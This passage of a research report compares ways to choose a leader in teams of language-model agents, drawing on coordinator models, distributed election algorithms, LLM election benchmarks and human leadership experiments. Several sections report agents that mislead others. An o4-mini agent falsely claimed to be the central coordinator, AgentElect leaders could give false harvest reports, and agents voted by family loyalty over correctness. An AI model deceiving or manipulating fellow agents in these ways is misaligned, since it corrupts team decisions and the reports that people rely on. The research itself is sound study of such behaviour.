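The average score rose from 0.689 to 0.773 with large models, but only from 0.627 to 0.632 with a mixture of small models. The small models' scores improved in knowledge and writing but fell from 0.560 to 0.540 in mathematics and from 0.665 to 0.627 in software. Choosing the next agent well seems to help most when some of the available agents can do what the problem needs.

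The coordinator also came to rely on a few strong agents, especially among the large models. Some of its gain may therefore come from learning which agents are good in general, which a builder could find out once and use to choose a fixed team. The coordinator also needed much more computing power than the small models, because it was built from a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, five times as many as the largest of them.

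TRINITY shows that a small model can coordinate much larger ones. Xu and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to direct seven others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of up to five turns, the coordinator reads the problem and the transcript, then scores the seven models and three roles: thinker, worker and verifier. The thinker plans and divides the problem, the worker carries out a step, and the verifier either accepts the solution, which ends the process, or asks for changes.

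Xu and colleagues discarded the coordinator's own text and used only the numbers inside the small model, adding a small set of weights to turn those numbers into scores. They trained the weights by making about 32 random variations, running each 16 times and moving towards the more successful ones. In all, they trained fewer than 20,000 parameters, but this took between 1,500 and 40,000 complete runs, each with several calls to the larger models.

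On four benchmarks, TRINITY reduced errors by an average of 21.9% relative to the next-best method. At that rate, if the next-best method failed on 20 questions out of 100, TRINITY would fail on about 16. On three of the benchmarks, it came close to a ceiling that counts a question as solved if any of the models solved it alone.

A selector that reads only the description would normally fall well short of this ceiling. If X and Y succeed independently within each subject, at least one of them solves 92% of all problems, but choosing the better model for each subject solves only 82%. TRINITY can do better because it consults several models on the same question and has one of them check the result.

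TRINITY's thinker is the closest thing in these systems to a leader chosen for the problem. TRINITY might make X the thinker for the merger question and replace it with Y once the forced sale becomes known. However, TRINITY divides the leader's job. The thinker makes the plan, a verifier decides whether the answer is good enough, and the coordinator assigns both roles. Each new thinker must also read the transcript, which adds to the computation needed for each change.

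### Coordinators that lead

In other systems, the trained coordinator leads the team itself. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that divides a problem, writes instructions for the workers and decides which of them may communicate. It can also call itself as a worker. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) lists agents and tools together as options, so that one small model can learn to split a task and send out several parts at once.

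These models adapt the plan to each problem, but they lead every time, so they count as leaders appointed in advance. Their success would support training one good leader rather than choosing among several.

| System | What it reads | What it chooses | Does it choose a leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasRouter | The question | Layout, number of agents, roles and models | No |
| Puppeteer | The task and the work so far | The next agent | No, a worker |
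| TRINITY | The question and the transcript | A model and its role for the next turn | Partly, when it picks a thinker |
| Conductor | The problem | Subtasks, workers and their links | No, it leads |
| Master Orchestrator | The task and its current state | Subtasks, agents and tools | No, it leads |

None of these systems uses the problem description to choose a single agent that divides the work, directs the others and decides the answer, so the evidence for choosing a leader this way is indirect. It shows that software can often match models to questions, and that this sometimes improves results, but it doesn't show how much the best leader varies from one problem to the next.

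### The selector as a central decision-maker

With a selector, the builder appoints the selector instead of the leader, and the selector then affects every problem the team receives. If it fails to respond, the team has no leader. If it routinely gives contract disputes to an agent poorly suited to them, the team does worse on all of those disputes, and each failure looks like that agent's mistake.

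Choosing the leader from the problem description makes errors harder to trace. A person who finds fault with the leader's briefs also has to ask whether another leader would have written better ones, and can only find out by running the problem again with a different leader. The builder has to test the selector as well as every candidate it might choose.

A selector that acts once has less power than a leader because it doesn't see the workers' reports and can't change the answer. A coordinator such as the puppeteer has more power than that selector, because it decides at every step whose work enters the record and when the work ends. No agent is the permanent leader under this design, but the coordinator alone still decides who acts.

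Builders can limit the damage by naming a default leader. The software might choose X unless the selector predicts, within a few seconds, that Y will do better by at least 0.10. In the example, Y would still lead on clearly legal problems, where its advantage is 0.35. X, which does best on average, would lead on problems that the selector can't classify.

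## The case for letting the agents elect their leader

A selector names the leader before work begins, but the agents could also elect one themselves, either at the start or after seeing how the work is going. Elections in distributed computing only have to produce a leader that every machine recognises, but people who favour elections among AI agents usually hope for a leader that the other agents have found to be good at the job.

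### The bully algorithm

*Elections in a Distributed Computing System* (Garcia-Molina, 1982) treats an election as the first step in getting the surviving machines to work together again after a failure. The paper's bully algorithm elects the running process (a program on one of the machines) with the highest identification number.

Suppose processes 1 to 5 work together under process 5, which crashes. Process 2 sends it a message, gets no reply within the time limit and starts an election:

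1. Process 2 sends an election message to every process with a higher number, namely 3, 4 and 5.
2. Processes 3 and 4 answer, so process 2 drops out and waits for a result.
3. Process 3 sends election messages to 4 and 5. Process 4 answers, so process 3 drops out too.
4. Process 4 sends an election message to 5 and gets no answer.
5. Process 4 announces to 1, 2 and 3 that it is the new leader.

This takes 12 messages: six election messages, three answers and three announcements. If process 1 had noticed the crash instead, the election would have taken 19. When process 5 restarts, it announces itself and takes the job back, which is why this is called the bully algorithm.

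The method works only if every process knows how long a reply can take. If process 4 were slow rather than dead, process 3 might give up on it and announce itself as leader, and the team could have two leaders. *Leader Election in Distributed Systems with Crash Failures* adapts the bully algorithm to networks without a known time limit and points out a flaw in Garcia-Molina's definition of an election for such networks. Language-model agents have a similar problem, because an agent may take two seconds or ten minutes to reply, depending on how long it reasons.

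### Terms and majorities in Raft

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a method for keeping identical records on several machines. A leader decides what enters the record and regularly sends the other machines a short "heartbeat" message to show that it is still running. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each term begins with an election.

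Suppose the leader in a group of five machines crashes in term 7. Each of the other four waits a random time, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds, for a heartbeat. The machine with the shortest wait starts term 8, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each machine has one vote per term and gives it to the first candidate that asks, unless that candidate's record is less up to date than its own. A candidate needs three of the five votes to become leader.

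The random waits make split votes uncommon. If a request takes 5 milliseconds to reach the other machines, the chance that a second machine becomes a candidate in that time is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5}{150}\right)^4 \approx 0.13.$$

Even then, one of the two may get three votes. If neither does, the machines each wait a new random time and hold another election in term 9.

Two candidates can't both win the same term, because they would need six votes between them and there are only five. *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016), a set of slides, adds that each machine saves its vote to disk. Otherwise a machine could vote, crash, restart and vote again.

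A group of $n$ machines needs $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ votes to elect a leader, so it can lose $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ machines and still elect one. A group of five can lose two machines, but a group of four can lose only one, the same as a group of three.

Raft guarantees at most one leader per term, but leaders from different terms can exist at the same time. If a network fault cuts off the leader of term 7, the others can elect a leader for term 8 while the old one still acts as leader. The old leader can no longer get a majority to confirm new entries, and it steps down once it receives a message with the higher term number.

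Neither method checks whether the leader is competent or honest. The bully algorithm compares only the machines' numbers, and Raft checks only whether the candidate's record is up to date. Both also rely on every machine following the rules. A faulty process could claim to be number 99, and an elected Raft leader could send out false entries for the others to copy. Blanton (2026), in a university lecture, presents elections as a way to handle a single point of failure, but notes that replacing a failed leader requires a way to detect the failure. A team that relied on heartbeats for this would keep a leader that sent them regularly, even if its briefs were terrible.

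Builders can use this kind of election for AI agents with few changes. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes Aegean, a protocol that gives each agent one vote per numbered term. The elected leader sends out the task and runs rounds in which the agents refine their answers. If progress stops, the agents move to the next term and try again. Ordinary code can count the votes and measure the waits, so the language models don't have to discuss the candidates.

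### Whether language models can agree on one leader

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of five coordination tasks, one of which, leader election, tests whether language models can settle on a leader by discussion. Each agent knows its own name, its neighbours' names and the total number of agents, but can send messages only to its neighbours. All agents send their messages at the same time, for $2D+1$ rounds, where $D$ is the number of steps between the two agents furthest apart. This allows enough time for information from each agent to reach every other. Each agent then answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it is the leader, and the run counts as a success only if exactly one agent answers "Yes".

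The table gives the share of successful runs across networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents combined. All the agents in a network ran on the same model.

| Model | Successful elections |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 |
| o4-mini | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 |
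| Llama 4 Scout | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.19 |

The low scores are roughly at or below what random guessing would achieve. If $n$ agents never communicated and each answered "Yes" with probability $1/n$, exactly one would do so with probability $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which averages 0.40 over the three network sizes. Llama 4 Scout scored about the same, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored half that.

Scores on the benchmark as a whole generally fell as networks grew from 4 to 16 agents. Grötschla and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents. Its success rate fell steadily as the networks grew and was near zero on all five tasks at 100 agents.

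These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. However, a few lines of code could do the task without error for a team of any size. In each round, every agent passes on the alphabetically last name it has seen, and after $D$ rounds they all have the same name. A builder who only needs the agents to agree on a leader should therefore use code, and have the language models vote only if their opinions of the candidates are useful.

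### Elected leaders and a shared resource

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studies elections in a simulation called AgentElect, where candidates do differ in ways that matter. A group of agents harvests a common resource, such as fish in a lake. Each agent tries to get a large catch, but the simulation ends for everyone if the stock runs too low. Whatever remains after a harvest grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum.

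Let $S$ be the stock, $M$ the maximum, $\rho$ the growth factor and $k$ the number of agents. The most that each agent can take while still letting the stock return to its maximum is

$$\psi = \frac{S\rho - M}{k\rho}.$$

With eight agents, a full stock of 100 and a growth factor of 2, each agent can take up to 6.25 and the stock will still return to 100. At that limit, they take 50 in total, and the remaining 50 doubles to 100.

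In most elections, four of the eight agents were candidates and the other four voted. The candidates' instructions gave them different attitudes. Altruistic candidates put the group first even at their own expense, and prosocial ones also aimed for a large total catch. Individualistic candidates cared mostly about their own catch, and competitive ones tried to do better than the rest. In each of up to six cycles, every candidate wrote a policy, the voters read all four policies and voted, and the candidate with the most votes became leader. All eight agents then chose their catches in private. Only the leader saw the true figures. It gave the group a report, which could be false, before the agents discussed what to do next.

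Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including some with 20 agents. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader. The table shows the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leader | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Groups that survived to the end |
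|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected, average | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Fixed, average | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

A fixed prosocial leader did much better here than elected leaders on average. The average for fixed leaders is low because it includes the competitive leader, which no sensible builder would appoint. Without that leader, the average is 189, compared with 179 for the elected groups. A builder who knows that a candidate is prosocial should probably appoint it. An election is more useful to a builder who doesn't know, because it lets the group avoid or remove a bad leader, as Faulkner and colleagues point out.

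This comparison is a little unfair to elections because the losing candidates stayed in the group and kept fishing. With one candidate of each type, the competitive one took about 11.5 units per cycle, almost twice the sustainable amount. The ranking of elected and fixed leaders also varied. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents with mostly selfish candidates, the harvest was 207 under elected leaders and 173 under a fixed prosocial leader.

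The comparison with leaderless groups doesn't isolate the effect of the election. Those groups contained only voters, with neutral instructions, and no agent wrote a policy for them. Some of the 55.4% may come from having a written policy, or from including agents instructed to care about the group.

The voters mostly chose well. In groups of eight with one candidate of each type, the prosocial and altruistic candidates together received between 3.0 and 4.0 of the four votes per cycle, and the competitive candidate often received none. The individualistic candidate did better among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents under some conditions, particularly when the instructions allowed lying.

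Managing a common resource is very different from solving a problem. The agents in AgentElect all know how to fish, but they have to agree to limit their catch. Voters can learn most of what they need to know about a candidate from a policy such as six units each. In the merger team, all the agents are trying to find the right answer, and the leader has to be good at dividing the question and comparing the reports. Voters can learn little about that skill from a candidate's promises. The fishing groups also learn how much stock is left after every cycle, while the merger team gets no such feedback during its work.

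### Votes that follow a label

Voters can also split over something irrelevant to the job. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents played an election game. The agents came from three to five families of open-weight models (which anyone can download), such as Gemma and Qwen. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others. The group succeeded if one candidate received at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. No agent gained anything by electing a member of its own family.

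In some runs, each agent's instructions listed its own model family and those of the other agents. The table compares these runs with runs in which the agents saw no labels.

| Agents | Success, labels hidden | Success, labels shown | Rounds, hidden and shown | Tokens, hidden and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 and 9.8 | 91,000 and 161,000 |
| 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 and 10.5 | 114,000 and 208,000 |
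| 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 and 10.9 | 216,000 and 403,000 |

When the labels were visible, agents appealed to family loyalty to win votes. About 60% of the messages in groups of 12 named a model family or its maker, while no message did so when the labels were hidden. One agent switched its vote to a GPT candidate, arguing that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". The agent was itself a Qwen model, but the researchers had shuffled the labels in that run and its instructions called it a GPT agent. Across the experiment, the factions followed the labels the agents saw much more closely than the agents' actual models. Factions formed even when the researchers used colours instead of family names.

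The 75% rule probably makes these factions a bigger obstacle to agreement. In a group of nine with three agents from each family, a candidate needs seven votes and so must win support from all three families. A simple majority would require only five votes, which would make agreement easier but let two families outvote the third.

In this game, the agents had little besides the labels to judge candidates by. They were choosing a representative to speak to humans, but the game didn't test how well a candidate would do that. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore repeated the election with 198 difficult science questions from GPQA, and counted the elected leader's answer as the group's. Showing the labels reduced the share of correct answers from 82% to 75% with nine agents, and from 72% to 64% with twelve. These figures count a failure to elect anyone as a wrong answer. In one run, a Qwen agent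 had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It then switched to the wrong answer, and its candidate won with seven of the nine votes.

Builders can avoid most of this by hiding the labels from the agents. The software can still record which model each agent uses, for routing or finding faults. The results are therefore a strong argument against telling voters about model families, but a much weaker one against elections.

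### Judging a leader by its work

The best argument for elections is that agents can vote after seeing one another work. The merger team, for example, could replace X, the financial specialist, with Y, the legal one, once it learned of the forced sale. The agents could also replace a leader that stopped responding, without waiting for a person to notice.

Suppose five agents vote between X and Y before the work begins, and each has an independent 0.6 chance of picking the better leader. The majority is right with probability

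$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68.$$

If each agent's chance of being right rises to 0.8 after a round of work, the majority is right 94% of the time. With the success rates used earlier for X and Y, the team's success rate would be 0.68 if it always chose X, about 0.73 if it elected a leader before the work, and 0.80 if it held the election after the first round. The 0.80 is too high, though, because the team may already have spent a round under the wrong leader, and a new leader has to read what the team has done so far.

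For these votes to be well informed, the agents have to see one another's work. In a centralised team they usually can't. The operations agent may notice that its own brief is vague, but it doesn't see the news agent's report and can't tell whether the news agent would write better briefs. The builder would have to send every report to every voter, which would give up some of the savings that made a central leader attractive.

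There is also little evidence that agents would use this information well. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a system for teams of robots that run on language models, the robots read one another's plans and campaign speeches and then vote. The winner leads until the task is finished, and later discussions can reassign work but not change the leader, so the vote depends on the candidates' proposals rather than their performance. In AgentElect, by contrast, voters can remember how earlier leaders performed. GPT-4.1 voters favoured prosocial candidates in the early cycles, and altruistic ones gained support later, which may be a response to experience. Guo and colleagues also tried elected leaders among their household helpers, but none of these studies tested whether a team working on a hard problem can recognise a poor leader from its work and replace it with a better one.

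### Persuasion, shared errors and cost

Voters may choose the most persuasive candidate even if another would lead better. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them. In another AgentsNet task, four o4-mini agents had to choose coordinators, and three had correctly worked out that every agent was linked to every other. The fourth then claimed that all the links ran through itself and that it should be the only coordinator. Two of the others believed it, and the group failed. A candidate could win an election with a similar false claim. An agent that volunteers to lead may also be no better at it than the others, as is the case with some human volunteers.

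More voters don't help if a persuasive candidate has misled most of them. If each voter's chance of picking the better leader falls to 45%, a majority of five is right only 41% of the time, so the team would do better to let one agent choose alone.

Copies of one model with the same instructions and evidence will also often make the same mistake, whereas the figure of 0.68 for five voters depends on their making mistakes independently. If the copies always voted alike, five votes would be no more accurate than one, and the team would be right 60% of the time. Using different models should help, provided the builder hides the labels that split Del Giudice and colleagues' groups into factions.

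A majority can also approve a poor answer from a leader it has elected. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example with seven agents whose answers vary in quality. Agent 4 becomes leader, and agents 4 to 7 vote to accept its answer, although other agents have better ones. The agents vote on one proposal at a time, so they never compare the leader's answer with the better ones. This is a serious weakness when the leader proposes its own answer. It matters less when the leader combines the workers' reports, as in the merger team, because a good leader would compare the answers before the vote.

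Elections by discussion also use many tokens. The bully algorithm needed twelve short messages to replace process 5. Del Giudice and colleagues' groups of nine used about 91,000 tokens to choose a leader, even with the labels hidden, before doing any other work. A full election after every round would add about that many each time. Asking each worker for a one-word vote on whether to keep the leader, and holding a full election only if most of them want a change, would use far fewer.

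## The case for choosing leaders by lot or in turn

An election can go to the most persuasive candidate, and a profile that exaggerates an agent's abilities can mislead a selector. Choosing by lot avoids both problems because nothing the candidates say about themselves affects the result. The software picks an agent at random and tells the team which one leads. Under rotation, the agents lead in a fixed order, each for a set number of rounds. Raft's elections already work a little like a lottery because each server waits a random time before standing for election.

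### What a lot gives up

A lot is as likely to pick the worst agent as the best, which matters more when the agents' success rates differ widely. With the earlier success rates of 0.68 for X and 0.67 for Y, a lot between the two gives an average of 0.675, almost as good as always choosing X. Adding a third agent that succeeded on only 0.40 of problems would lower the average to 0.583.

A lot should therefore be judged against the other ways of choosing that the builder actually has. Suppose leadership skill varies among the candidates with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the team picks the candidate with the highest score on some measure, such as a test or a rating of self-confidence. If the measure has a correlation of $\rho$ with leadership skill, the chosen leader will on average be better than one drawn by lot by

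$$\rho\, k\, \sigma,$$

where $k$ is the number of standard deviations by which the top scorer typically exceeds the average. For five candidates with normally distributed scores, $k$ is about 1.16. A test with a correlation of 0.24 would then gain about 0.28 standard deviations of skill. A measure unrelated to skill would gain nothing, and one with a negative correlation would do worse than a lot.

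The way a team chooses its leader can also change how people behave afterwards. If the others defer too much to a leader because they know it was chosen on merit, the team loses some amount $d$. Choosing by lot is better whenever $\rho k \sigma$ is smaller than $d$. Experiments on human groups give some evidence about both quantities.

### Human groups with random leaders

In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998) gave small groups an exercise about survival in an emergency. According to Corporate Rebels, a consultancy, some groups were led by the member who scored highest on a leadership questionnaire, and others chose their own leader. The "random" leader was the person whose surname came first in the alphabet.

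In the first experiment, with 188 students, groups with randomly chosen leaders did better than groups with systematically selected ones. The second, with 167 participants, had the same result. Groups with randomly chosen leaders also did better than groups with no appointed leader in that experiment, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision. In a third experiment, people who didn't know the results failed to predict them.

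If the questionnaire were useless, the two kinds of leader would have done about equally well. The random leaders did better, so either the high scorers led worse than average or the selection itself did harm. Haslam and colleagues suggest the second explanation, though only as a possibility. Leaders who know they have won on merit may assert their superiority, which weakens the group's sense of a shared identity.

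A later experiment gives clearer evidence of harm from the selection itself. In *The strength of weak leaders*, Buechel, Klößner and colleagues (2019) paid people for accurate guesses and let them revise them over several rounds. Each team was a star network with the leader at the centre, so the other members saw only the leader's answers. The leader was the most competent member, the most self-confident member or one chosen at random.

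Teams with randomly chosen leaders did better than teams with self-confident leaders and as well as teams with competent leaders, although a competent leader should have been an advantage. Buechel and colleagues concluded that announcing how the team had chosen its leader gave the non-random leaders too much influence. Members were also slow to revise their own guesses, so much of what they knew never reached the rest of the team. In *The strength of weak leaders*, an article in the research magazine Horizons, Buechel adds that random leaders paid more attention to their team members' opinions.

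A calculation shows how too much influence can cancel out a leader's greater skill. Suppose five agents estimate the merged company's revenue, and four of them have independent errors that are typically \$50 million. The fifth is the leader, with a typical error of $s$ million. If the team gives the leader's estimate a weight of $w$ and divides the rest equally among the others, its typical error in millions is

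$$\sqrt{w^2 s^2 + \frac{(1-w)^2\, 50^2}{4}}.$$

| Leader's typical error | Weight on the leader's estimate | Team's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| \$50 million | 20% | \$22.4 million |
| \$50 million | 60% | \$31.6 million |
| \$35 million | 34%, the best weight | \$20.3 million |
| \$35 million | 60% | \$23.3 million |

The more accurate leader is worth having if the team gives its estimate the right weight. At a weight of 60%, the team does slightly worse than it would with an average leader whose estimate counts no more than anyone else's.

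### Separating the leader from the team

A team may succeed because its leader leads well or because its members are good at the task. In *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by randomly assigning each manager to several teams. An earlier version, *How Do You Find A Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), gives the design and results in detail.

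The experiment had 555 participants, who formed 728 groups of one manager and two workers. Each group solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems for eight minutes, and its score was its lowest score on the three types. The manager decided who worked on which type and could change this at any time. Only the manager could see the group's score, but the manager had to ask the workers which type of problem was holding it back.

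Everyone had taken individual tests on the same types of problem beforehand. Weidmann and colleagues used these to predict the score $G_g$ of each group $g$:

$$G_g = \gamma_M X_{M} + \gamma_W X_{W} + \epsilon_g.$$

Here $X_M$ is the manager's skill at the problems, $X_W$ is the workers' skill, and $\epsilon_g$ is the part of the score these skills don't explain. A manager's contribution is the average of $\epsilon_g$ over the four groups the manager led. Suppose the equation predicts scores of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0 for a manager's four groups, and the groups score 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. They beat their predictions by 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, so the manager's contribution is 0.25.

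One group could have a large $\epsilon_g$ by luck, but a manager whose groups keep beating their predictions is probably helping them. Four groups are too few to judge one person accurately, so Weidmann and colleagues mainly estimated how much managers differ. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a group's score by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for a one-standard-deviation increase in the workers' skill. To check whether the differences between managers were due to chance, they randomly reassigned people to groups 5,000 times on a computer, and differences this large appeared in about 4% of cases.

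Good managers were better at noticing wasted effort. In 16% of groups, at least one person finished the session on a type of problem that was already so far ahead that more work on it couldn't raise the group's score. For a manager one standard deviation above average, the rate was 8%.

### Volunteers and managers drawn by lot

Before the group work, all participants rated how much they wanted to be the manager, from 1 to 10. In 20 sessions the job went to those who wanted it most, and in the other 19 it was assigned by lottery. Groups led by those who wanted the job most scored 0.125 standard deviations lower than groups with lottery managers (p = 0.09). Adjusting for differences in skill and background reduced the gap to about 0.10 standard deviations.

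The 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted gap runs from about −0.27 to +0.02. It is probably too narrow, because the standard errors were calculated as if the groups were independent, although each manager led four of them. The result is good evidence that volunteers are not much better than people drawn by lot, and weaker evidence that they are worse.

Participants who wanted to be in charge also overrated their own performance, and were 0.41 standard deviations more overconfident than the others. Among those who became managers, the ones who rated their own people skills highly tended to do worse on a test of recognising emotions, and they contributed less as managers.

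A lot is a reasonable choice when the only alternative is to take volunteers, but a good test is better than either. Among the experiment's lottery managers, scores for economic decision-making (the ability to allocate resources well) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) each correlated at 0.24 with a manager's contribution. When Weidmann and colleagues simulated choosing managers by their decision-making scores, these managers did better than both the volunteers and the lottery managers. The published paper adds a study of retail stores, in which measures of the store managers' skills strongly predicted sales.

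### A lot among the best three

A team can also test candidates and then choose by lot among those who pass. The University of Basel adopted this method after powerful families had gained too much control over the appointment of professors. Under a law of 1718, the electors drew lots among up to three suitable candidates. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment, based on this procedure, that tested whether drawing lots makes leaders less likely to abuse their power.

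In one experiment, 864 students were divided into 144 groups of six and took a general-knowledge test. In a third of the groups the top scorer became leader, in another third the leader was drawn by lot from all six members, and in the rest the leader was drawn by lot from the top three scorers. Each leader then chose how to divide a sum of money. The fairest option gave all six members 210 units each, and the default gave the leader 220 and the others 190 each. One selfish option gave the leader 270 and the others 130 each, and the other gave the leader 370 and the others 10 each.

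The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish option. Overconfident leaders are those who overestimated their own test score.

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues emphasise the results for overconfident leaders. In their statistical model, a clearly overconfident leader had a 42.3% chance of choosing selfishly after winning on score, 32.4% after being drawn by lot from all six, and 10.2% after being drawn by lot from the top three. They argue that winning a competition confirms such leaders' belief that they are exceptional, while being chosen by lot reminds them that they were lucky.

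The other leaders showed the opposite pattern, which Berger and colleagues leave to future research. The three methods produced almost the same number of selfish choices overall, so a builder or a company that doesn't know which candidates are overconfident has little reason to expect that choosing by lot will reduce abuse. Leaders chosen by lot were also somewhat less competent. Top scorers had answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers, while leaders drawn from the top three had answered only about 3.5 more.

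### Human leaders with AI workers

The leaders and followers in these experiments were all people. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, replaced the followers with AI agents. They had 249 people each lead six teams of three humans and six teams of three GPT-4o agents. About half started with the human teams and the rest with the AI teams.

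Each team had to solve puzzles such as identifying a rare fish and the virus that had infected it. Every member held some clues that the others didn't have. Followers could communicate only with the leader, as in a centralised team. The leader questioned them, combined the clues and assigned a probability to each of five possible answers. Sometimes the clues could only narrow the answers down, for example to two equally likely ones. Leaders scored more points the closer their probabilities were to the correct ones.

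Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI agents, with a correlation of 0.67 between their scores on the two tests. Chance affects both scores, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Weidmann, Xu and Deming put it at 0.81 after correcting for this. Some of the correlation could come from skills that help a leader with any followers, such as typing fast or solving puzzles alone. Controlling for these skills and fluid intelligence lowered the correlation to 0.52, or 0.69 after correcting for chance.

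Good leaders of both human and AI teams asked more questions and had more back-and-forth in their conversations, but they didn't write significantly more words. A positive tone was less important with AI followers (coefficient 0.115) than with human ones (0.245). People who were keener to lead AI agents were also more overconfident, and the correlation (0.29) was almost the same as for human teams.

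This makes it more plausible that some findings about human teams apply to AI workers, but it doesn't show that AI leaders behave like human ones. The method would suit AI leaders well. A builder could give each candidate several random sets of workers, predict each team's score from the agents' individual scores, and average the differences between the actual and predicted scores. This would measure how well a candidate leads separately from how well it does the task alone. The test with AI followers cost \$23 per human participant, and the human version cost \$114. A test with AI leaders would need no human participants.

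### Which causes could apply to AI agents

The leader's excessive influence is the cause most likely to carry over to AI teams, because AI workers can also give too much weight to a leader's answer, especially if their instructions describe the leader as the best agent for the task. However, the builder doesn't need to choose the leader by lot to avoid this. In Buechel and colleagues' experiment, the harm came from announcing how the team had chosen its leader, and software can appoint the best agent without telling the workers why. The workers would still know which agent leads, so the builder should check whether they give its answers too much weight anyway.

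Agents' overconfident claims about themselves, in profiles or campaign speeches, could mislead AI teams too. Choosing a leader by lot avoids relying on such claims, but so does testing candidates on past performance, which also has a chance of finding the better leader.

Resentment seems less likely to matter. The explanation Haslam and colleagues propose depends on people identifying with their group and disliking a leader who acts superior. AI workers have no careers or pay to compare, and nothing in the merger team's task gives them a reason to work less hard under a leader they dislike. But language models learn from human writing, so a leader instructed that it is superior might write briefs that discourage workers from reporting its mistakes. A builder can test for this by changing the leader's instructions.

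Hubris, as Berger and colleagues use the term, requires a leader who can take something from the others. The leader of the merger team has no money to keep, so the result has little bearing on its work. The result is more relevant to the fishing groups in AgentElect, but there the candidates' instructions largely determined how selfish they were. A builder who can change those instructions has a more direct remedy than choosing the leader by lot.

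Choosing a leader by lot is most useful for AI agents when the builder has no reliable test of leadership and the candidates seem about equally good. If all the agents run on the same model with the same instructions and tools, the builder can appoint any one of them. Rotation also helps when one of the agents may be faulty, because no agent keeps the role for long.

### A coordinator that changes every round

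Distributed computing has used rotation for decades. In 1996, Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg published an algorithm that lets several processes agree on one value even if some of them crash. The processes take turns as coordinator. With $n$ processes numbered from 0 to $n-1$, the coordinator of round $r$ is process

$$r \bmod n,$$

the remainder when $r$ is divided by $n$. With five processes, process 2 leads round 7, because 7 divided by 5 leaves 2, and it leads again in round 12. Each round works as follows:

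1. Every process sends the coordinator its current value and the number of the round in which it last changed that value.
2. The coordinator waits for messages from a majority, counting its own. It picks the value with the most recent round number and sends it to everyone.
3. Each process adopts the value and sends an acknowledgement. If a process concludes that the coordinator has crashed, it sends a refusal instead.
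4. If a majority acknowledges the value, the coordinator announces it as the decision, and each process passes the announcement on before stopping.

If process 1 crashes at the start of round 1, the others wait until they suspect a crash and then turn to process 2. They don't need an election because the order is fixed in advance. If process 1 was only slow, the mistake may waste a round, but it can't lead to two different decisions. Any two majorities of the five processes share at least one member, so a later coordinator always receives any value that a majority has already accepted. That value has the most recent round number, so the coordinator has to choose it.

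The algorithm works as long as fewer than half the processes crash and the processes eventually stop suspecting at least one working process of having crashed. A team of AI agents could use the same rule to decide who leads each round. Like the bully algorithm and Raft, though, the rule doesn't check whether the leader is competent or honest.

### One bad agent in twenty rounds

Suppose one of five agents always leads badly, nobody knows which one, and the team works for 20 rounds. If the team draws one leader by lot for the whole job, it has a one-in-five chance of 20 bad rounds and otherwise has none. If the agents take turns, each leads four rounds, so the team has exactly four bad rounds. The team could also draw a new leader before every round.

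| How the team fills the role | Average number of bad rounds | Chance of no bad rounds | Chance of more than five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for all 20 rounds | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| A new draw every round | 4 | 1.2% | 20% |
| Rotation | 4 | 0% | 0% |

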